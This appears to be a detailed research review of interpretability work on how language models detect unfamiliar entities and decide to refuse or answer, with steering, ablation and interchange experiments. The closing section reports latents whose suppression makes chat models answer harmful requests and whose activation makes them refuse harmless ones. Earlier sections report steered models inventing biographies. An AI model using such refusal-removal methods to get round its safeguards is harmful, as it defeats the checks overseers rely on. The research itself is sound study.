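A harder test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent should therefore be active on most of them and the known-entity latent on few.

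| Share of new songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent active | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latents did not activate on many of the songs, including nearly half in the two Gemma models. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. New songs often share titles with older ones or use everyday phrases, which could explain some of these failures. Even so, an inactive unknown-entity latent is poor evidence that the model knows the song.

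The researchers also concluded that token predictability alone could not explain the latents. After "LeBron", the token "James" is easy to predict, while the last token of an obscure name usually isn't, so a latent that responded to predictable tokens would look like a latent for known entities. To test this, they compared each latent's value at a token in ordinary web text with the probability the model had given that token beforehand. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.000 and 0.067.

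That conclusion is better supported for the unknown-entity latents than for the known-entity ones. A latent that is rarely active can't have a large correlation with anything as variable as token probability. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on for a fraction $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\delta$ is how much more predictable its tokens are than the others, in standard deviations. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, $r$ would be only 0.077. The measured value was 0.067, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.9. This is a rough calculation, because the latent's values vary when it is active, but it suggests that its tokens are noticeably more predictable than average. For the unknown-entity latents the predictability explanation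 implies a negative correlation, and none of the three models had one of any size. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens were equally predictable would have been a more direct test.

### Raising and lowering the refusal rate

The researchers then tested whether the latents affect the behaviour of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They turned the unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and used 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if it contained one of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

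The unedited model declined some questions in every category. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost all questions, and removing that latent's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues also give examples of individual replies. Asked where LeBron James was born, the unedited model correctly named Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-entity latent turned up, it replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces. Asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the unedited model declined to answer. With the known-entity latent turned up, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

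The evidence that the known-entity latent causes the model to invent answers is much weaker than the evidence that the unknown-entity latent causes it to refuse. In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues reported that steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals in three of the four categories. In the final version, they say only that steering "slightly reduces" refusals. The Wilson Brown reply shows that this kind of steering can produce an invented answer, but not that it usually does.

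The amount of steering also matters. An appendix shows the model's replies, at increasing steering strengths, to a question about where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Barnhorst was unknown to the model under the study's definition.

| Steering strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find any information about him |
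| 500 | Believes the question is about a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of his name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Changes his name to "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |
| 1,100 | Garbled sentence linking him to baseball |
| 1,200 | Stray text, then a stock refusal |

The main experiments used steering strengths between 400 and 550. On this question, about half that strength was enough to make the model refuse, while a strength of 500 made it say something false about the player instead. One question can't establish the best strength, but it shows that stronger steering does not always lead to more refusal.

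Many of the refusals also cite a lack of real-time information, which a model doesn't need to name the birthplace of a retired athlete. These stock phrases may be a habit that Gemma 2 learned in chat training. Steering could trigger the habit without changing any estimate of what the model knows, and counting phrases can't show whether such an estimate changed.

Removing the direction from the weights is in one respect better evidence than steering, because it shows what happens when the model can't use the direction, whereas steering adds a large amount of it. Refusals fell after the removal, so something along that direction contributes to them, though not necessarily the latent's own activity. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in knowledge refusal, which is a claim about the direction rather than the values the latent normally takes.

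### Weaker effects in two larger models

The refusal experiments showed a similar but weaker pattern in Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team searched Llama Scope from scratch and again found the best general latents in the middle layers. The chat version of Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, so refusals had little room to increase, and the team also asked about known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate, and removing its direction from the weights lowered it, but steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

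Llama's unknown-entity latent is also less selective. It was active on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, compared with 0.5% for the one in Gemma 2 2B, so it probably responds to many things other than unfamiliar names.

The Llama results make it less likely that the unknown-entity finding is specific to Gemma or to one SAE, since Llama Scope comes from a different laboratory and uses a different SAE design. The known-entity latent had only a small effect on refusals in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama, so the Llama results don't provide similar support for it.

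### Why the base model's dictionary matters

The SAEs behind these latents were trained only on activations from base models, which have had no special training in when to decline a question. Google added that during chat training, and its technical report on Gemma 2 mentions examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. Yet directions from the base model's SAEs strongly affected refusals in the chat model.

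Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. On this account, the base model already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, perhaps because this helps it predict text. Chat training then only has to connect the signal for unfamiliar names to declining to answer. That would be a smaller change than building a detector from scratch, and it fits other evidence they cite that fine-tuning often reuses a model's existing abilities.

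The experiments are consistent with chat training repurposing these directions, but they don't test this directly. They show that the directions exist before chat training and affect refusals after it. One direct test would be to steer checkpoints from different stages of chat training and see whether the effect on refusals grows. A search through a base model's dictionary could also have missed a second detector that chat training added.

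### From a name to a fact

The researchers also looked at what the latents might do inside the model. They started from an existing account of how language models recall facts, which has two main steps. Attention heads in early layers combine the pieces of a name at its last token, so that "LeBron" and "James" are represented there as one person. Heads in later layers then move facts about that person from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

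They checked this account in Gemma 2 by activation patching. One prompt concerned a known entity and another an unknown one, for example "LeBron James joined the" and "Wilson Brown joined the". For the first the model favours "Lakers" and for the second, say, "Warriors". The researchers copied one activation at a time from the known prompt into the unknown one and measured how far the prediction moved towards "Lakers":

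$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m(\text{unknown prompt with patched activation})}{m(\text{known prompt})}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for "Lakers" minus its score for "Warriors". A recovery of 1 means the patched activation fully restores the preference. The important activations were at the last token of the name in earlier layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers, as expected from the two-step account.

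Two of the attention heads that carry facts in Gemma 2 2B are head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer 20 head promotes tokens such as "NBA" and "basketball". For the German city of Detmold, the layer 20 head promotes "German" and "Germany". Both heads attend more strongly to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

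An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier token by comparing two vectors. The current token supplies a query $q$, and the earlier token supplies a key $k$, which the head computes from that token's residual stream $h$ with a learned matrix $W_K$. The better the two match, the more the head reads. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that the entity latents act through the key. Leaving out some rescaling that the model also does, steering the name's last token by $\alpha d_j$ changes the match by

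$$q \cdot W_K(h + \alpha d_j) - q \cdot W_K h = \alpha\,(q \cdot W_K d_j)$$

If $q \cdot W_K d_j$ is negative for the unknown-entity latent, turning that latent up makes the head attend less to the name, so fewer facts reach the end of the prompt. If it is positive for the known-entity latent, turning that latent up has the opposite effect.

Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it for unknown entities. The effects were strongest in the attention heads that carry facts. For the Gemma models, these experiments used a steering strength of 100, at most a quarter of that used in the refusal experiments, so the effects are less likely to reflect general damage from steering too strongly.

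The team then compared each entity latent with ten random latents over 100 prompts, averaging the effects over the later attention heads. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the entity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
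| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Gemma 2 9B is the clear exception, since its best unknown-entity latent did no better than most random ones. The second-ranked latent passed nine of ten comparisons, but testing a second latent gives an extra chance of success. This result also means that the latent that best detects unknown entities in that model is not the one that best controls attention to them.

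These results support the claim that the latents can control attention, but they don't establish that the latents cause the natural difference in attention between known and unknown names. The heads could attend less to an unknown name simply because it carries no facts for them to match, with little effect from the latent. One test would be to suppress the unknown-entity latent at its ordinary values and see whether attention to unknown names recovers, but Ferrando and colleagues only turned the latents up. They call the steering results "compelling evidence" that the directions regulate attention, though in the abstract they describe this part of the work as an initial exploration.

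Lower attention also wouldn't explain refusal on its own, because a model that fails to retrieve a birthplace could still guess one, as Gemma 2 2B did for Leo Barnhorst. The patching used unfinished sentences rather than the questions put to the chat model, and no experiment linked the size of the change in attention to the chance of a refusal.

### Asking the model whether it knows

To test whether the latents also affect what the model says it knows, the researchers asked it "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no", repeated the question for many other entities, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced the model's preference for "Yes" when the entity was known, while steering with the known-entity latent increased it when the entity was unknown.

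The second effect was slight, and at baseline the model preferred "Yes" even for entities it knew nothing about. A model can evidently detect unfamiliar names without answering honestly about them. Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly.

In an abstract still on the conference website, Ferrando and colleagues write that their results show that models can have self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. In the final paper, they write that the results suggest that models might have it, and that any such knowledge may be specific to recalling facts. The later wording fits the evidence better, because a latent that distinguishes names by how much the model can recall about them could represent either the model's abilities or the name's familiarity. Models can usually recall more about familiar names, and the yes/no test doesn't separate the two explanations.

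### A separate latent for wrong answers

A model can recognise a film's name and still get its release date wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search, for latents whose activations differ between right and wrong answers. They left out refusals and read the activations just before the answer begins, at a token in the marker that opens the model's turn, because they thought information about the whole question might collect there.

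Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the researchers used the older Gemma 2B chat model and an SAE that Joseph Bloom had published for layer 13 of its 18. They ranked latents by t-statistic, again using each latent's worst result across categories. They excluded players because the model declined almost every question about them.

The best latent had an AUROC of 0.732, which means it was higher on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. With a threshold chosen on separate data, it reached an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of wrong answers that the latent flags with the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

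On ordinary text, the same latent responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game whose platforms are to be announced. Its decoder direction promotes words with a similar meaning. The researchers had not selected the latent for this meaning, so the match makes it more plausible that the latent represents missing information in general rather than some quirk of the questions. They also found latents with a similar separation in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using three of its Gemma Scope SAEs.

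They call these latents "uncertainty directions", but they did not steer or ablate them, so the evidence is only correlational. An AUROC of 0.732 is useful for flagging answers to check, but many wrong answers would still go unflagged. Latents that predict errors also cannot necessarily be used to prevent them. In the later multiple-choice study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, latents predicted mistakes about as well, but editing them made as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct.

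## Does the model itself rely on the entity-recognition latents?

In October 2026, Che and Li tested whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B relies on the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had published. They used the original entities and labels, and reproduced the association and the steering effect. But when they changed the latents only within their natural range, the model declined to answer about as often as before.

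### Repeating the original experiments

On 800 entities from the original test set, the known-entity latent (number 7957) separated known from unknown names with an average AUROC of 0.874. The unknown-entity latent (number 11898) scored 0.745. The association therefore holds for names that were not used to select the latents. The unknown-entity latent is the weaker detector, although it has the larger effect on refusals.

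Che and Li then steered with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400, the lowest in the original range, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Knowledge refusals rose from 33% to 79%, with increases of 42 to 52 points in each of the four categories.

They scored the replies differently from Ferrando and colleagues, who had searched for stock phrases. A language model sorted each reply into one of six types without information on whether it came from a steered run. On 574 replies that two people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy for knowledge refusal was 0.94. Phrase matching would have put the steered refusal rate at 92.3% instead of 79%, so at least 53 of the 400 steered replies contained a stock phrase but the model did not classify them as refusals. The original scoring probably exaggerated the effect, though most of it remains.

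Under the new labels, the steered refusals also vary more than they would if steering only triggered one habitual phrase. Of the 316 refusals, 116 expressed uncertainty, 105 rejected the entity or the premise of the question, 79 claimed some inability, such as lacking access to information, and 16 simply declined.

### How far steering moves the latent

A steering strength of 400 is hard to interpret until one knows what it does to the latent's own value. With $w_j$ for the encoder weights of latent $j$, adding $\alpha d_j$ to the residual stream changes the latent's score by

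$$\Delta z_j = \alpha\,(w_j \cdot d_j) \approx 400 \times 0.2825 = 113$$

On unedited questions about unknown entities, the score at the last token of the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Steering raised the median to 117.8, almost four times that maximum.

Che and Li tried to separate the effect of the latent from the effect of such an extreme value. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, they set the latent at that one token to either 15.5, which is near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, or 117.8.

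| Latent 11898 at the last token of the name | Questions declined (of 400) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 | |
| Set to 15.5 (high but natural) | 154 | +1.5 |
| Set to 117.8 (reached by published steering) | 196 | +12.0 |

The 95% interval for the natural value's effect at this token is −1.2 to 4.2 points, so any effect is small. The latent controlled refusal at this token only when set to values that it never reached naturally on these questions.

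Even the extreme value produced an increase of only 12 points, compared with 46 under the published steering. The published method also edits the later tokens of the prompt, up to where the answer begins. Those edits seem to account for most of its effect, although the two experiments used different questions from the same pool. Che and Li did not try natural values at all of those tokens together, so their result applies only to the name's last token.

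### Exchanging values between known and unknown names

The interchange tests measure how much of the ordinary difference in refusals the latents can account for. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 of the same type about unknown ones. They calculated the installation and removal scores in the same way as for the subject–verb agreement latents, but used the share of questions the model declined instead of its preference for a singular verb.

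The unedited model refused 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity questions, a difference of 41. Copying the unknown-entity latent's values from the unknown names into the known names turned 13 answers into refusals and 8 refusals into answers. This net gain of 5 refusals gives an installation score of 5/41, or 0.12. The table lists all four tests.

| Latent and test | Answers that became refusals | Refusals that became answers | Score | 95% interval |
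|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity, installation | 13 | 8 | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Unknown-entity, removal | 8 | 11 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Known-entity, installation | 10 | 8 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |
| Known-entity, removal | 5 | 13 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.39 |

For the known-entity latent, installation means giving a known name the low value found on an unknown one, and removal means the reverse.

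All the intervals include zero and stay below 0.4. This is good evidence that neither latent alone carries most of the difference at this token, but either could still make a modest contribution. If the true installation score for the unknown-entity latent is 0.12, a rough calculation suggests that the interval would just exclude zero with about 480 pairs.

The small scores are unlikely to come from edits that were too weak. To change the unknown-entity latent's score by one unit, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units of its decoder direction, more than the latent contributes when its value rises by one. The average gap in natural values between matched names was only 4.6 units, about a twenty-fifth of the shift caused by the published steering.

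The low scores are stronger evidence that these latents are insufficient than that the model does not use them, because the matched names also differ in many other ways, including which facts the model can retrieve about them.

### The same entity under a rarer name

Another test compared common and less common names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the model answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. The known-entity latent also had a higher value for common names.

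Che and Li then copied parts of the model's internal state from the common-name question into the rare-name one. Copying the whole residual stream at one token and layer raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full advantage of the common name. Copying only the known-entity latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6, so that value alone is not enough to produce the advantage.

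This result concerns correct answers, whereas the other tests concern refusals. It is also weaker evidence against the idea that the latent helps later layers retrieve facts. If the model doesn't connect "BFP4F" with the game, there may be no facts at that token to retrieve, however active the latent is. The full residual stream can supply both the facts and any signal that the name is familiar.

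### Testing familiarity without the dictionary

The latents could fail because the SAE represents familiarity badly, so Che and Li built a dense direction each for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B from the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. They used separate entities to build the directions, and placed both at the last token of the name in layer 15.

They also ran downstream rescue on these directions, which they did not do for the latents. An edit in an earlier layer made unknown names look more familiar and lowered the refusal rate. They then restored the direction's natural value at layer 15 while leaving the earlier edit in place. With $R$ for the share of questions that the model declines, the score is

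$$\text{rescue} = \frac{R_{\text{restored}}-R_{\text{damaged}}}{R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{damaged}}}$$

In Llama, the unedited model declined 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities. The early edit reduced this to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262. The rescue score is therefore 13/50, or 0.26.

| Dense direction | Pairs | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
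| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

In Llama, replacing the direction's values on known names with its values on unknown names produced almost the full difference in refusals between the two groups, but removing those values from unknown names changed refusals little. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient to produce the difference, but mostly unnecessary for refusal at that token. This would be expected if the model had several mechanisms for refusing, each sufficient on its own.

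Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Removing the direction eliminated 61% of the difference, so the model depends on something along it. Installing the direction reproduced only 27%, possibly because Gemma needs both unfamiliarity and something else before it declines. The low rescue score also suggests that the early edit affected refusals mostly by other routes.

For Gemma, these results are the best evidence that the idea behind the original finding is at least partly right. The tests used the same 148 pairs for the dense direction and the latents, and this sample was large enough to detect the dense direction's effects. The model relies on information about familiarity at that token, but the two published latents seem to hold little of it. SAE latents can also score high on these tests, as the subject–verb agreement set in Pythia-70M did.

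### Why deleting the direction everywhere did more

When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. But removing the latent's unknown-entity value at one token had almost no effect.

The weight edit affects far more of the computation. Refusal may depend on tokens after the name, especially those just before the answer, or on later layers that write the same information again. Changing the weights blocks all of these routes at once. Che and Li saw a similar gap in their refusal control, where an edit everywhere had a much larger effect than an edit at a single token. They also cite earlier ablation studies in which later parts of a model compensated for disabled parts.

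The interchange test changes only the value of latent 11898, whereas the weight edit also removes contributions from other latents whose decoder directions partly overlap with that latent's.

Phrase matching could also account for some of the gap. Ferrando and colleagues used random latents as a control for steering but not for the weight edit, so there is no direct baseline for judging the size of the fall.

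A stronger test would exchange the latent's natural values at every token from the name to the start of the answer. It could also exchange a group of latents related to familiarity. If the scores rose a lot with more tokens, the model would be using the latent across the prompt. A rise only with more latents would mean that the model uses a signal the dictionary has split across several latents.

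### A replication on a Qwen model

Vicentino looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning that none of the four large public suites covers. The best latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a probe at the next layer and 0.859 for a dense direction. The intervals for the latent and the probe overlap, and Vicentino treats the methods as statistically indistinguishable. The association also appears in this second model family, but the SAE offered no advantage in detecting it.

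Steering with a single latent did not improve the model's choice of when to decline, which is evidence that such steering does not give useful control. Vicentino then ablated 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of the same size, and could have been mistaken for a way to reduce hallucinations.

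Checking the answers led to the opposite conclusion, that the model was inventing more. On questions about known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers fell from 8% to zero. The share of all other replies, which would include refusals, must have fallen from about 30% to 23%.

The ablation gives some evidence that the model uses the 200 latents, since they evidently affect how it answers. But it doesn't show that the model uses them to judge its own knowledge, because removing them could harm recall in other ways. Only 8% of the answers about supposedly known entities were correct before the ablation, so it was also hard to tell whether accuracy depended on the latents.

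### Perfect detection on invented names

A different latent in Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example of one that is associated with invented names but does not control refusals. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Gemma Scope latent 15356 at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Multiplying its value by up to 50 did not change refusals and reduced the number of correct answers by two.

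Latent 15356 failed to control the model here, but the unknown-entity latent does raise refusals when steered hard. The depth of latent 15356 may matter. It is in layer 22, only four layers from the end of the model, and Galeone and colleagues found that switching off attention from layer 17 onwards did little harm to the answers. If the model has already moved the information it needs from the name's tokens to later ones by then, changing the activations at the name is unlikely to affect the answer.

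The perfect detection score also needs some caution, because the questions were few and hand-built, and many of the invented names look invented. The length of a name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. Galeone and colleagues answer that one attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, and that the odd spelling of invented names cannot explain this result.

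They describe the gap between detection and control geometrically. They built a "detection direction" by subtracting the output vectors of confident opening words, such as "Paris", from those of cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately", and built a refusal direction the same way from other words. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, where 1 would mean the same direction. They interpret this as a small but real alignment.

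The cosine similarity between the two directions may only reflect shared words. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", but they give "It" opposite signs. This overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11 if all the word vectors were unrelated and equally long. The steering failures are better evidence of a gap than the cosine. Adding the difference between average activations on the two sets of questions also made refusals less common, even though that difference separated the sets perfectly.

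Galeone and colleagues got better results by tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about made-up but plausible-sounding things, while the model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. The tilted direction acts through the words that begin a refusal, so its effect is little evidence of how the model normally decides whether to answer.

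### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Models can have a clear signal of familiarity and never use it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. It measured how concentrated activity was among a layer's MLP units just before the model answered, and did not use an SAE.

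These measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size, and famous from obscure real names about equally well. Answer accuracy depended much more on model size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct.

| Bielik model | All five correct, strict scoring (of 42) | All five correct, lenient scoring (of 42) |
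|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The strict scoring penalised some answers only because they were cut off, but the lenient scoring shows the same trend. Even in the smallest model, activity differed between famous and invented athletes, although the model rarely described the famous ones reliably. Across 2,520 answers about athletes of all three kinds, the four models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

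This evidence shows only an association, and it suggests that the entity latents might track familiarity rather than whether an answer will be right. Among the famous athletes, the same activity measures separated right from wrong answers no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word did.

In a follow-up on twelve models, Brzezinka found that only one family, Google's Gemma 4, included a model that regularly declined to answer. Gemma 4 12B declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities. The largest models from the three other families never declined, although probes could distinguish real from invented names in all of them. Gemma declined in 52% to 64% of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of answers about cities. Evidently, a familiarity signal leads to refusals only if the model has also learned a policy for refusing, and that policy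 can depend on more than familiarity.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 12B along a dense direction between familiar and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them. These pushes were about 39% and 13% as long as the residual-stream vector, compared with roughly 200% in the original Gemma 2 experiments. Pushes of the same length in random directions ruined the text without producing refusals.

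This is much stronger evidence of control than the original known-entity latent provided, and the method does not use an SAE. It does not settle whether the model itself relies on the direction, because the steering acted on every token, including those of the answer. Brzezinka says that edits confined to the prompt would be needed to show that the model's natural estimate of familiarity contributes to its decision to decline. The same athletes were also used to both build and test the direction.

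The study also gives a reason not to rely on correlation alone. For questions about obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity measure barely predicted which ones the model would decline, with an AUROC of about 0.6, but steering with the familiarity direction changed those refusals completely.

### A related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can feed directly into any later layer. With it, they graphed which features raise or lower the activations of others on a given prompt.

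In their account, the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt promote a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names promote them further. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers. With the invented name Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the group, and the model declines with an apology.

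When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the question about which sport Batkin plays, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. Turning the same features down for Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. The researchers also examined a naturally occurring mistake, in which the model credited the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually led to a refusal. This is consistent with the model recognising the name but lacking the particular fact.

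This is independent evidence for association and control, from a different model and method. The evidence for sufficiency and use is weaker. The edits had to be large compared with the features' natural values, a problem Che and Li also found in the Gemma steering, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

The account suggests a reason to re-examine the known-entity latent in Gemma. Its removal score of 0.20 was the highest of the four, and came from giving unfamiliar names the latent's value for familiar ones. If recognition suppresses a default refusal, this change should reduce refusals, but the score's interval touches zero.

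A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for such a circuit in the base model with Gemma Scope transcoders. Adding 4,697 features specific to the Michael Jordan prompt, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" for Michael Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. These features probably include ones for basketball itself, so this is not a clean test of recognition. Deleting the 106 features shared by three known people did less damage than deleting 535 random ones. This is informal evidence that the model does not use a small, common set of recognition features, though a base model has no learned refusal for them to suppress.

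### The decision to answer, traced through whole components

The model's decision can also be studied without dividing its activations into features. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the model's scores for its most likely opening word of an answer and its most likely opening word of a refusal:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refusal}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. In ten chat models, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The questions were unanswerable for reasons such as a missing passage or an unknown future, so the study is about declining for lack of information in general, not about recognising names.

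$\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable gate and trained all the gates together. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Components labelled as favouring an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those labelled as favouring refusal, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

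This is evidence that the model's choice depends on certain components, and it is compatible with a familiarity signal that exists but is outweighed by a stronger tendency to answer. The components' labels are less certain, because the gates respond to whether a component pushes towards answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that had no effect on answerable questions and pushed towards refusal on unanswerable ones could therefore be labelled as favouring an answer. This may partly explain why amplifying the "refusal" components, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer.

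## Which features lie behind safety refusal, and what do jailbreaks do to them?

Chat models also refuse harmful requests that they could easily answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 chat models has one dense direction whose removal stops this safety refusal. The direction indicates how strongly a model leans towards refusing, but not which part of the request caused that or what a jailbreak changes. Researchers have used released SAEs to investigate both questions.

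### Concepts that can trigger a refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early latents that feed into the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured $r$, the strength of the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and used its gradient to score every Gemma Scope latent in an early layer:

$$g_j = \sum_t d_j \cdot \nabla_{h_t} r$$

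Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in that layer. Adding a high-scoring latent to the prompt would push the model towards refusal, even if the latent is not already active there.

The researchers wrote three harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse: a strategy for hugging a person, a way to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay. Gemma answered all three. The highest-scoring latents mostly represented a harmful reading of the request, such as sexual content for the hug, infectious disease for the experiment and scams for the payment. Adding one of these latents made the model refuse and give a matching reason. The infectious-disease latent, for example, produced a warning about a potentially dangerous pathogen. The lowest-scoring latents for the hugging request included ones for farewells and social gestures.

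This is good evidence of control, because the edits were fairly restrained. Lee and colleagues steered only the prompt tokens, so the steering could not directly produce the words of the refusal, and they usually set the strength to the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for the latent. Steering random latents had less effect on the refusal direction. The matching reasons are weaker evidence. One reader of the post commented that a model seems to decide to refuse first and justify the refusal afterwards.

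The experiment identifies concepts that could trigger a refusal, but it doesn't show which concepts do so when a request is actually harmful. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked the layer arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts by hand.

### Why the first word of a reply is a poor guide

In May 2025, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues began instead with requests that models refuse (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*). They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to study the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

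Attribution patching needs a single number to explain, such as the difference between the scores for two answers. A refusal takes several sentences, so researchers have to choose a number to represent it. Yeo and colleagues based theirs on the first word of the reply, since refusals often start with "I", as in "I cannot", and helpful replies with something like "Here". But a reply that starts with "I" can still go on to help. When they ran attribution patching on all of Gemma's latents, the top results included latents for creativity and programming syntax, which have no obvious connection to refusal.

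They therefore narrowed the search first. In each layer they kept only the few latents whose decoder directions were closest to the dense refusal direction $v$, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_j, v) = \frac{d_j \cdot v}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Yeo and colleagues then used attribution patching to estimate how much each remaining latent affected the first word of the response, averaged the estimates over the prompt's tokens, and kept the top 20 latents. Attribution patching requires a second run for comparison, usually on a harmless prompt of the same length. They instead reran the harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed, so they didn't have to write matched pairs of prompts.

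The 20 latents were tested by setting their values below zero and counting harmful replies to 100 requests from each of three benchmarks. The two-step search found latents with a strong effect in both Llama and Gemma. Selecting latents only by their similarity to the refusal direction was enough in Llama but not in Gemma, and selecting them only by attribution patching did much worse. Setting the latents to positive values made both models refuse harmless instructions.

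These results show that the latents control refusal throughout a reply, not only in its first word. They don't show that the model relies on the latents' ordinary values, because an SAE latent never naturally goes below zero. The search also depended on the dense direction for both the shortlist and the comparison run. It can divide that direction into parts, but it would probably miss any route to refusal that doesn't pass through that direction.

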